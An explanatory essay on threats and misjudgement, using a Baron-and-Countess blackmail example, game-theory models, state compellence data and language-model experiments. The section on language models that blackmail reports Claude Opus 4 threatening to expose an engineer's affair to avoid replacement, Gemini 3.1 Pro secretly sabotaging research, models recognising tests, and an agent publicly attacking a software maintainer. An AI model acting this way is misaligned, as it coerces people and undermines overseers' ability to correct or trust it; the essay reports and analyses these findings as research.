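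A would-be criminal can test at any time whether crime is worthwhile, and soon learns that it isn't. An accuser can test the belief about the river only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Even if a false accusation succeeded, he would seldom be able to use what he had learned, so he doesn't take the risk. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would disappear much faster, because anyone tempted by crime could test it directly.

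A false belief of this kind could also keep a town free of threats. Suppose the Countesses wrongly think that a Baron will expose them even after they pay. They then refuse, because they expect to lose 110 by paying and 100 by refusing. Barons occasionally try a threat and learn that it doesn't work. A Countess would have to pay a Baron to learn that Barons keep their word, but she gets so few letters that the knowledge seems worth little. If the Countesses knew the truth, they would pay, and the threats would return.

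Misjudged payoffs can survive in the same way. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) models players who have wrong payoffs in mind and don't suspect it. After each round, the players correct the payoffs for whatever just happened and choose again, until nobody wants to change. The end point is called a stable misinformed equilibrium. A Countess who thinks she would lose 100 if exposed, when she would lose only 5, reaches one immediately. She pays, correctly notes a loss of 10, and never revises the 100 because she is never exposed.

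An agent can also have the relevant evidence but consider only theories that can't explain it. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium for such cases in 2016. Each player has a set of models of how its actions lead to outcomes, and the true model may not be in the set. In equilibrium, each player gives weight only to the models in its set that best fit the outcomes its own behaviour produces, and acts optimally given those beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by taking the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the model assigns to it. The model with the lowest average over all outcomes fits best.

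For example, a Baron might assume that all Countesses are equally likely to pay. Half of those he meets live in town and pay 98 percent of the time, while the other half live at court and pay 86 percent of the time. The single rate that best fits his experience is 92 percent, just above the 91 percent he needs for a threat to be worth making, so he threatens them all. On average, he gains 7.8 from each threat in town and loses 5.4 from each one at court. More experience only makes him more confident in the 92 percent rate. His threats at court leave both sides worse off than if he made no threat, but he will keep making them until he considers that the two groups might differ.

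A false belief may also last because it is useful. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2019) give each player a rule that distorts its view of what the other is doing. Each player responds optimally to this distorted view. In a biased-belief equilibrium, neither player would do better with a different rule, given the other's rule.

Heller and Winter show that every game has such an equilibrium in which one player's belief stays fixed whatever the other player does, while the other player sees accurately and adapts. A Countess who always believes the Baron is bluffing will refuse, and a Baron who knows this doesn't threaten her. She is 10 better off than if she had judged him correctly and paid. A Baron with an unshakable belief that every Countess pays can gain in the same way. If they both have such beliefs, he threatens, she refuses and they each lose 100. That outcome is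 not an equilibrium, because either would have done better by seeing the other accurately.

Biased beliefs about other agents can work as commitments if those agents can see them and the holder can't drop them when they become inconvenient. In a class of games that includes Chicken, Heller and Winter find that stable biases take the form of wishful thinking. A driver may overestimate how likely the other is to swerve, but doesn't underestimate it. Experience may not correct this optimism if the optimism makes other drivers swerve.

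### Hostility that starts by accident and later ends

Hostility that begins in mutual fear can leave both sides worse off, and it sometimes ends without anyone organising its end. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains how. In its model, members of two groups take turns, and each deals once with the previous member of the other group and once with the next. Each act is either peaceful or aggressive. As in their later model of mistrust, normal people are peaceful if they expect peace in return, while bad people always attack. The members of a group are either all normal or, with a small probability *μ*₀, all bad.

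A peaceful act looks aggressive with probability *π*, while an aggressive act never looks peaceful. Each group member sees only the other group's last act and doesn't know how any quarrel began. Someone who sees apparent aggression therefore suspects that the other group is bad and acts aggressively. The next person sees real aggression and does the same, so a single misperception can start a long spell of hostility.

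The hostility ends because aggression gradually stops being good evidence about the other group. The longer the two groups have dealt with each other, the more likely it is that somebody misread something along the way. After *t* steps, a person who sees aggression should put the probability that the other group is bad at

*μ*ₜ = *μ*₀ / (*μ*₀ + (1 − *μ*₀)(1 − (1 − *π*)ᵗ)).

This value falls towards *μ*₀ as *t* grows. At some step *T*, it is low enough that a normal person tries a peaceful act, whatever the other side seems to have done. If the other group is normal too, peace returns until the next misperception, and the count starts again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this is the only equilibrium in their basic model.

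Suppose mutual peace is worth 1, mutual aggression is worth 0, and a peaceful person who faces an aggressor loses 1. There is a 10 percent chance that the other group is bad and a 1 percent chance of misreading a peaceful act. A person who sees aggression at the first step is 92 percent sure that the other group is bad. By the twelfth step, a person who sees aggression is just under 50 percent sure, and so tries peace.

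If misperceptions are ten times rarer, people take apparent aggression more seriously, and the first attempt at peace comes at step 118. Hostility starts less often but lasts longer, and two normal groups still spend about 6 percent of their time in it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show more generally that making misperceptions rarer doesn't bring normal groups close to permanent peace unless the prior fear that the other group is bad also shrinks. Hostility also lasts longer when being peaceful towards an aggressor does more harm, or when mutual peace is worth less.

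The spells of conflict depend on people not knowing how the quarrel began. If a group learned that the other side had misread one of its own peaceful acts, it would realise that the later aggression was only a response, and would make peace. The cycle continues even if people can see any fixed number of recent acts or remember a fixed number of old grievances, though attempts at peace then come at irregular intervals. If people don't know how long the two groups have been dealing with each other, they try peace at random, about 8 percent of the time in the example with a 1 percent error rate.

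Other assumptions make conflict or peace permanent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky contrast their model with one by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, in which information about a group builds up and the groups end up in either lasting war or lasting peace. They also note that if the players faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by attacking even a peaceful opponent, everyone would always attack.

The Baron's position is closer to that prisoner's dilemma. If he learns that a Countess is harmless and will pay, he has more reason to threaten her. So hostility that comes from mutual fear may end once neither side has reason to be afraid, while profitable threats continue.

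### What communication changes

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds messages to a similar model. An older member of one group meets a younger member of the other, and they simultaneously choose peace or conflict. The older one remembers a single encounter from her youth, possibly wrongly. Before they choose, she can give up some of her payoff to send a private reassurance. If sending it required no sacrifice, the message would be useless, because every sender wants the receiver to be peaceful, including one who plans to attack.

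According to Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, normal senders who remember an attack sometimes send a reassurance if doing so reduces their payoff by a moderate amount, while those with peaceful memories stay silent. Senders from bad groups imitate the reassurance just often enough to keep the receiver undecided. These messages make conflict start less often but don't change how long it lasts. If people misread one act in ten, a spell of conflict lasts ten encounters on average.

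Two parts of this argument fail. A sender with peaceful memories thinks the other group is more likely to be normal, so she should expect more benefit from sending a reassurance than an alarmed sender does. If an alarmed sender is just willing to send one, a sender with peaceful memories should be eager to, but the proof has this inequality backwards. The result about how long conflict lasts relies on a range of low costs in which receivers are sometimes peaceful towards senders who will certainly attack, which a rational receiver would not be. The results on private messages are therefore conjectures for now.

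Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's finding about publicity depends less on these steps. They suppose that a reassurance sometimes leaks, so later generations know about it and what followed. If peace followed, everyone knows that both groups are normal, and the groups can remain peaceful for good. If conflict followed, everyone may come to expect conflict, and the best response to an expected attack is to attack. Permanent peace and permanent conflict are both possible, no matter how rare leaks are.

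In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, people attack because they suspect that the other group is bad, and conflict ends because this suspicion weakens with time. But after a public failure, two groups can keep fighting even if each thinks the other is probably normal, because each expects the other to attack.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend private channels unless institutions can rally the public around a first success. Their claim that leaked failures prolong conflict relies on the same faulty range of costs. Caution still makes sense, because if a private attempt at peace fails, only the people involved know about it, so it can't lead everyone else to expect a fight.

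## What do threats between states, people and AI models show about misjudgement?

We can easily tell when the Baron's threat is mistaken, because the example specifies everyone's payoffs and the Countess's policy. With real threats, outsiders usually know only what each side did. To tell whether a threat was mistaken, they also need to know what the threatener expected, and few historical records or experiments include that.

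### How often threats between states fail

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another materially change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. Political scientists call such threats compellent, as opposed to deterrent threats, which aim to preserve the status quo. The targets complied fully in 87 cases (41.4 percent).

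By Schelling's condition, a threat with a 41.4 percent chance of success is worth making only if the threatener's loss from carrying it out would be less than about 0.71 times the gain from success. For the Baron, the loss would be 10 times the gain. But the condition assumes that the threatener always carries out a failed threat, and states often back down.

Many of the failures also had nothing to do with misjudgement. Sechser counts partial compliance as failure. His data include bluffs by states that had little hope of success, and they would also include ultimatums meant to provoke a refusal. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914, before the period he covers, seems to have been one, since Austrian leaders wanted a justification for war. Sechser kept insincere threats in the data because their insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight.

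Other failures may have been gambles that lost. In Slantchev's game of tough and weak challengers, the defender resists half of all challenges even though both sides know the odds. States that judge each other correctly on average could therefore still see nearly 60 percent of their threats fail.

The data also leave out some threats that probably failed because of misjudgement. Sechser excluded threats without an explicit demand, since these might fail only because the target misunderstood them.

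When challengers mobilised troops or made some other show of force, 50 percent of their threats succeeded, compared with 12.5 percent of the rest. Perhaps targets doubt a challenger's resolve until it does something expensive or risky to demonstrate it. But states that mean what they say are also more likely to mobilise, so the difference may partly reflect which threats were sincere and which were bluffs.

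Stronger challengers succeeded less often. Those that spent more than their targets on their armed forces succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. Threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. Sechser argues that a powerful challenger gives its target more reason to protect its reputation by standing firm. If powerful states overlook this, they make the same mistake as the Baron who forgot that the Countess had a second blackmailer to think about. But powerful states may also make larger demands, and the raw success rates can't separate these explanations.

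Later research also found that nuclear weapons give states no great advantage in making threats. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that analyses more than 200 compellent threats, concludes that nuclear states succeed no more often than others. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

### What each side believed in the Cuban missile crisis

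Records that became available after the Cold War show some of what each side believed in October 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hoped to finish installing nuclear missiles in Cuba before the Americans found them, so that President Kennedy would have to accept them. American intelligence analysts had judged in September that he was unlikely to send such missiles, because Soviet leaders did not usually take such large risks. Both sides were wrong. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy responded with a naval blockade.

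On 27 October, Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles by force if the Soviet Union did not. He also secretly promised that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles.

The threat succeeded even though the American model of the target was wrong in two important ways. First, Khrushchev was closer to giving in than the Americans knew. He had already told his colleagues on 25 October that he was prepared to dismantle the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Second, the Americans thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000, and did not know that these troops had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, learned about those weapons only in 1992.

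In terms of Schelling's condition, the Americans overestimated the chance that the threat would fail because they misjudged Khrushchev's motives, and this made the threat look worse than it was. They also underestimated how damaging it would be to carry out because they misjudged Soviet capabilities, which made it look better. We can't tell from the threat's success which error was larger, or whether the threat would have worked without the promise about Turkey.

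### Experiments with people

In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs. In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), Deutsch and Krauss had pairs of telephone company employees play the owners of two trucking firms. Players earned more the faster their trucks arrived, but the short route had a single-lane stretch where the trucks could not pass each other. In some pairs, one or both players could also close the short route to the other with a gate.

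Sixteen pairs played in each condition, and every pair made 20 trips. Pairs without gates made an average joint profit of $2.03 in imaginary money. Pairs lost an average of $4.06 when one player had a gate and $8.75 when both did. Even players who had the only gate lost money on average.

The experiment shows that people can end up worse off when they gain the power to hurt each other. It doesn't show why, because Deutsch and Krauss measured how players used their gates but not what players expected their rivals to do. Players may have underestimated how stubbornly a rival would resist. They may also have cared more about winning than about profit, since the money was imaginary.

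In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (1996), Kagel, Kim and Moser studied hidden payoffs by having players in an ultimatum game divide 100 chips that were worth more money to one player than to the other. When only the proposers knew that the chips were worth more to them, they could offer about half the chips and appear fair. When both players knew what the chips were worth to each of them, they could disagree about whether fairness meant equal chips or equal money, and responders rejected unusually many offers.

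Here, removing an error about payoffs led to more conflict. Proposers whose offers were rejected had probably misjudged which standard of fairness the responder would apply, which is an error about motives. But this is inferred from the rejections, as it was for the Baron and Countess who shared a house.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can ask a language model for a prediction just before it acts, which they can seldom do with a government. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

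On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, and chose a public announcement and an action, which didn't have to match. Neither saw the other's choices until both had decided. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, hidden from the models, and used these values to measure how wrong the predictions were.

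| | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A positive bias means the model predicted more restraint from its rivals than they showed. GPT-5.2 tended to make this error, while Gemini tended to predict too much aggression. Payne suggests this may explain Gemini's own aggressive responses, much as in the spiral model.

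The scale makes the models look more accurate at low levels of conflict than they were, because the milder actions have similar values. A formal protest has a value of 3 and a border incursion a value of 50, so a model that predicted a protest but faced an incursion was still within 50 points of the correct value.

The most damaging errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without one and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one of these games, Claude had a commanding lead with one turn left and expected a nuclear test (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (850) and won.

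Gemini made a similar mistake near the end of a 20-turn game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for most of it. Gemini predicted all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725). A random accident built into the simulation then turned the strikes into full nuclear war.

The rivals seem to have treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a fixed trait. But an agent with the same goals throughout can hold back early and escalate late. Waiting keeps its options open while turns remain, but a losing player who waits on the last turn is certain to lose. On this reading, the rivals misjudged GPT-5.2's decision procedure because they didn't work out how it would respond to the deadline.

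Payne suggests instead that GPT-5.2's training gave it a strong but limited preference against escalation. If so, its rivals misjudged the strength of that motive. The predictions can't show which explanation is right, because the models predicted actions and not the reasons behind them. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

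One of GPT-5.2's written assessments looks more like an error about Claude's decision procedure. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but went beyond them 60 to 70 percent of the time at higher levels. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement or a lack of control. Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy, because Claude explained in its private reasoning why it was escalating. If that reasoning reflects how Claude chose, GPT-5.2 mistook a strategy for incompetence. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

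The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were almost the same. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but the other 208 cases include rivals who carried on as before. It would help to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

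These threats also differ from the Baron's because a nuclear threat in Payne's game can win territory directly, so a model may have reason to make one even if it doesn't expect its rival to back down. The instructions also encouraged firmness. In one scenario, the players were told that allies would desert them if they backed down, and in another that the side that struck first would probably survive. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

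Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents. A model that treats all opponents alike will make mistaken threats against unusual ones, as the Baron did when he assumed that Countesses in town and at court were equally likely to pay.

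A model's behaviour in a game may be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

### Language models that blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test of its model Claude Opus 4 that closely resembles the story of the Baron. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails which implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

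Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair unless the engineer cancelled its replacement. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to argue its case ethically, such as by pleading with decision-makers.

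The test measured whether the model would make a threat, not what it believed about the engineer, and those beliefs may hardly have affected its choice. The Baron would lose 100 if his threat was refused, but the model faced replacement whether it made no threat or made one that failed. If its only goal was to avoid replacement, even a tiny chance that the engineer would give in would justify the threat. A high rate of blackmail therefore doesn't show that the model overestimated its chances.

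Newer models seldom resort to blackmail in the published scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. However, each of the 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method had only three runs. A model that blackmailed people in one run out of five would show no blackmail in three runs about half the time.

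The models may also have recognised the test. A reader commenting on *From 8B to Frontier*, an independent set of blackmail tests, suggested this as the reason for the very low blackmail rates in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *AI Self-Preservation Is Probably Due to Instruction* describes similar tests in which Claude's written reasoning showed that it usually knew it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic document that reports high rates of unspoken awareness in the blackmail test, estimated from a model's internal activity.

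Models can misbehave even when they suspect a test. In another fictional scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. That is too few runs to show whether suspicion changed its behaviour. But a model that thinks the engineer is fictional has little reason to work out how a real one would respond, so these tests are poor evidence of how well models judge people.

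Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case of attempted coercion. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was not a threat in the Baron's sense, because the agent did the harm first. A target who has already been harmed has less reason to give in, unless he expects more harm or thinks giving in would undo the damage. The agent may have misjudged this, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone what it expected.

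### What models say about decision theory

The blackmail tests put the model in the Baron's position. How it would respond in the Countess's position may depend on its attitude to decision theory, which researchers have begun to measure. For *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues asked models from several companies about situations in which someone has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice. Some questions had agreed answers and tested whether a model could reason about such problems. Others asked for the model's opinion on cases where philosophers disagree.

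Attitudes differed considerably between models but were consistent across types of question. Models that reasoned better about these problems tended to favour evidential decision theory, whose followers pay in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of mechanical blackmail. It would be risky for a threatener to infer that these models would pay too, because the study measured opinions, and a model that endorses a theory when asked about it may not follow it when threatened.

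The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in a research agenda that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, because an agent considering a change to its decision theory has to judge the change by the theory it already holds. How future AI systems bargain may therefore depend on the attitudes of earlier systems or of the people who built them. The group also plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out ways of making conflict less harmful. So far it has only anecdotal evidence that most models reason poorly about such proposals.

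A more direct experiment could measure how well a threatener understands its targets' decision procedures. Researchers could give a model two targets with identical payoffs, one that pays when threatened and one that has a policy of refusing. The model would see each target's past behaviour and, before deciding whether to threaten it, state the probability that it would pay. Because the model would know both targets' payoffs, a wrong prediction could not be due to an error about their motives.

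## Can randomising, or mixing decision procedures, get agents out of a bad equilibrium?

A Countess who always pays invites threats, and one who always refuses loses 100 whenever a Baron misreads her. Several proposals offer a policy in between. People call them all "mixing", but they work differently.

An agent can randomise its response, for instance by rolling a die to decide whether to pay. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. An agent can also hedge between decision theories when it isn't sure which is right. A population can contain agents with different decision procedures, so that some pay and others refuse. Agents can also experiment by occasionally doing what they believe is a mistake, to find out whether it is one.

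### Giving in just rarely enough

Yudkowsky's rule for accepting unfair terms comes from the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains the rule using a sum of $10. A responder who considers an equal split fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if she accepted, so his expected payoff is just under $5, which is less than he would get by offering an equal split. If he tries to keep *k* dollars, with *k* above 5, she accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*. She sets that probability further below 5/*k* as *k* rises, so greedier offers earn him less on average.

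Rejecting every offer below $5 would deter unfair offers just as well, but she would get nothing whenever she received one. Under Yudkowsky's rule she expects about $3.33 from an offer of $4, and she accepts even an offer of $1 more than half the time.

Samin applies the rule to the game of Chicken, in which a driver who holds course gains 5 if the other swerves, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and both lose 100 in a crash. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would get 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair outcome. If one driver instead commits to holding course and the other swerves with probability *s*, the committed driver expects 105*s* − 100, which is below 2 when *s* is below about 0.971. So the other driver swerves 97 percent of the time and loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerved.

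For the Countess, the fair outcome is that the Baron never threatens her. He expects 110*p* − 100 from a threat if she pays with probability *p*, so she can deter him by paying with a probability just under 10/11. If he threatens her by mistake, she loses about 18 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. The table shows average results per threat when the Baron always carries out a threat she defies.

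| Countess's policy | Baron's gain | Countess's loss | Does an informed Baron threaten her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Pay 90% of the time | −1 | 19 | No |
| Pay half the time | −45 | 55 | No |
| Never pay | −100 | 100 | No |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the Baron to stay silent and for her to have a policy of paying 90 percent of the time. He would lose by threatening her, and she gains nothing by changing her policy because he never threatens her. Randomising therefore supports the same peaceful equilibrium as a refusal policy, but makes mistakes much less harmful.

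Paying 90 percent of the time also copes better with unresponsive threateners than refusing outright does. Refusing outright is better than always paying only if they make up less than a tenth of potential threateners, while paying 90 percent of the time is better than always paying as long as they make up less than 10/19, or about 53 percent. The Countess also doesn't have to work out whether a Baron has deliberately made himself unresponsive, since he would lose money by doing that.

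Randomising helps most against small demands, where a policy of always refusing is hardest to justify. If the Baron asks for only 1, she can pay with probability just under 100/101. She then loses about 2 on average from a mistaken threat, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

Randomising doesn't remove the need for commitment. If the die roll means the Countess should refuse, she can still save 90 by giving in, and she will if she follows CDT. The Baron knows this, so he will threaten her unless she is updateless or has bound herself to act on the roll.

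*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's own trial of the method before an annual performance review. He told his boss he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but would stay with 90 percent probability after an average rating, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

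His boss did not see the roll. The author explained that if he had lost, he would not have wanted to give more notice than necessary while he looked for another job. He had offered to fix the random number in advance in a form that his boss could check later, but the company thought this unnecessary. A blackmailer might need such proof even if an employer who trusts an employee may not. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to quantitative risk, colleagues might see the method as a nasty game and stop trusting him.

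### When the Countess has the wrong model

To choose her probability, the Countess needs to know how much exposure would hurt the Baron. Suppose she thinks he would lose 100, so she pays 90 percent of the time, but he would lose only 50. His expected gain from a threat is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

He therefore threatens her, and she loses 19 on average. A policy of always refusing would have deterred him. If she had known his true loss, she could also have deterred him by paying with a probability just under 5/6.

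Paying too rarely is a less serious error than paying too often. If she pays only 80 percent of the time when 90 would have been enough, she loses 28 instead of 19 from each mistaken threat, but informed Barons still leave her alone. Suppose half of all Barons would lose 100 from exposure and half would lose 50, and she can't tell them apart. If she pays 90 percent of the time, the Barons who would lose 50 threaten her, and she loses 9.5 on average per Baron, which is hardly better than always paying. If she pays 80 percent of the time, she deters both groups. Even if one Baron in twenty then threatens her by mistake, she loses only 1.4 on average per Baron.

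So when she is unsure of his payoffs, she should refuse more often. Samin recommends never giving in to a threatener whose payoffs are completely unknown. This advice also gives a Baron less room to deceive her. If he knows that she randomises, he wants to exaggerate how much exposure would hurt him, because she will then pay more often, though he still has to convince her that he would carry out the threat.

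The Baron may also be wrong about the Countess's policy. He gains by threatening a Countess who pays 92 percent of the time and loses by threatening one who pays 90 percent. By ordinary statistical standards, he would need records of more than a thousand threats to tell them apart, but he could much more easily recognise a policy of always refusing.

The Countess can announce her policy, but this gives her a reason to cheat. If she announced that she pays 90 percent of the time and then always paid, she would save 9 per threat. Ten payments in a row would not prove that she was cheating, since an honest Countess would produce such a run about a third of the time. A Baron who suspects her of cheating will threaten her, so it is in her interest to let him check her die.

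A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised the different problem of a proposer who fixes his offer before hearing the responder's policy. Announcing the policy can't change his offer, so the responder has to decide whether to roll the die anyway. Yudkowsky's rule requires her to roll it, because making an exception would reward proposers for fixing their offers early. Whether this is worth what she might lose depends on how many future proposers will learn what she did.

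### Repeated offers

The rule also fails if the responder applies it separately to each of a series of offers. Suppose the proposer first tries to keep $9 of the $10. If the responder refuses, he tries to keep $8, then $7, then $6, and finally offers an equal split. She accepts the four unfair offers with probabilities just under 5/9, 5/8, 5/7 and 5/6, and always accepts the equal split. He expects about $8.33 from the series and she expects about $1.67, although each unfair offer on its own would have earned him less on average than the $5 from an equal split.

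Rejecting all further unfair offers after refusing one won't deter the proposer if the responder still accepts a fair offer. He can ask for $9 and, if she refuses, offer an equal split, which earns him about $7.22 on average. To deter him, she has to choose her probabilities of accepting so that his whole plan earns him less than $5 on average.

A responder can treat her refusal as final, but then she loses some deals that would benefit both sides. A proposer may come back with a better offer because he has tried his alternatives and found them worse than he expected, and she may be unable to tell whether that is his reason or whether he is using a tactic.

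The Baron can use a similar trick. Suppose the Countess pays with probability 10/11, and after she refuses, he gives her one last chance before revealing the affair. If she rolls again, she pays on one of the two attempts with probability 120/121, and his expected gain rises from 0 to about 9.1. She should therefore roll only once for each threat and stick to the result. She can roll again if he makes a new demand the following year, because he has to risk exposure again.

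### Agents with different ideas of fairness

An opponent who makes an unfair offer may sincerely think it is fair. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) addressed this problem with an earlier scheme that doesn't use chance. An agent following it accepts a bargain that is worse for itself than the one it thinks is fair only if that bargain is also worse for the other side.

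His example is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play four times. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One agent considers it fair for both to cooperate throughout, which gives each of them 12. If they can't agree, they defect throughout and get 8 each.

Suppose the second agent demands to defect once while the first always cooperates, so that the first gets 9 and the second gets 14. The first should refuse, because accepting would reward the demand. But if the second agent sincerely thinks that 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair, the first can safely accept a bargain that gives it 10 and the second 11. Both get more than 8, and the second gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting the first agent's standard of fairness, so it has no reason to fake a different one.

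To find such a bargain, the agents use the procedure that could have settled the dispute over the inherited house. Each agent makes a series of offers that get worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. An agent's series might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with its own payoff listed first. The procedure fails if the agents' ideas of fairness are so far apart that one of them stops before the two series meet.

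One reader proposed removing the penalty, so that each agent gets exactly what the other considers its fair share. This wastes less, but it leaves each agent no reason to be generous, because its own payoff no longer depends on what it lets the other have. Another reader pointed out that a little spite or random error would then be enough to produce a bad outcome, which a small penalty prevents.

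The penalty must also outweigh the profit from exploiting a few agents who accept anything, as Yudkowsky noted in the discussion. Suppose 5 percent of responders in the ultimatum game accept any offer. A proposer who asks for $9 gets $4 more from each of them than he would from a fair split. To make the demand unprofitable, the other responders must hold his expected payoff below about $4.79, so they should accept with a probability of about 0.53 instead of 5/9.

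*Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the scheme by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

In the inherited house example, the 2013 scheme gives the Baron just under 6 and the Countess just under 5.71. Under the lottery, he proposes a split that gives him 7.14 and her 5.71, and she accepts with a probability just under 0.84. He again expects just under 6, but she expects only 4.8. The lottery wastes more because they both get nothing when she refuses.

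The lottery is more useful when there is no intermediate bargain to agree on. The 2013 principle rules out always paying a blackmailer, since he would end up better off than if he had kept quiet. By paying 90 percent of the time, the Countess adds an outcome missing from the payoff table, where both of them do worse on average than if he had kept quiet.

DiGiovanni objects that such policies prevent conflict only if the other side adapts to them or reasons in the same way. This objection applies to both schemes. In his example, an AI system called Friendly shares its makers' goals, and another called Clippy does not. Clippy refuses to join the 2013 scheme for the reasons that might have kept the Baron out of it. It is confident that Friendly would back down if Clippy stayed out, and it expects Friendly to demand more if Clippy joins. It also doesn't much mind a fight.

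Suppose, for illustration, that Clippy gets 10 if it stays out of the scheme and Friendly backs down, loses 20 if they fight, and gets 6 if it joins. It stays out if it thinks Friendly is more than 87 percent likely to back down. If it expects Friendly to demand more, so that joining would bring only 4, the threshold falls to 80 percent.

DiGiovanni's objection applies to the deterrent effect of randomising, but not to its effect on the damage. If a Baron believes that nearly all Countesses pay and never looks into this one's policy, she can't deter him. But if she pays 90 percent of the time, she loses 19 on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. She would lose only 10 if she always paid, so randomising is worthwhile only if enough other Barons do look into her policy.

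### Hedging between decision theories

A Countess's uncertainty about whether CDT or FDT is correct usually won't make her unpredictable. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) proposes that an agent with such uncertainty work out the value of each option under each decision theory, weight the values by its credence in each theory, add them up and take the option with the highest total.

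His examples are variants of Newcomb's problem. In the first, a reliable predictor puts a million doses of a life-saving drug in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing a stick of gum. According to CDT, the agent should take both boxes, but only the gum is at stake. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it should leave the gum, and a million lives are at stake. An agent with substantial credence in both theories should therefore leave the gum. In the second, the open box contains a million doses, and the closed box may contain another million and some gum. The stakes are now higher according to CDT, so the agent should take both boxes. In both cases there is a definite answer about what the agent should do, even though it is uncertain which theory is correct.

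The same method gives the Countess a definite answer. Suppose the Baron reads her perfectly and will certainly carry out his threat. By CDT, she is 90 better off if she pays. By FDT, she is 10 better off if she refuses. If *c* is her credence in FDT, she should refuse only when

10*c* > 90(1 − *c*), or *c* > 0.9.

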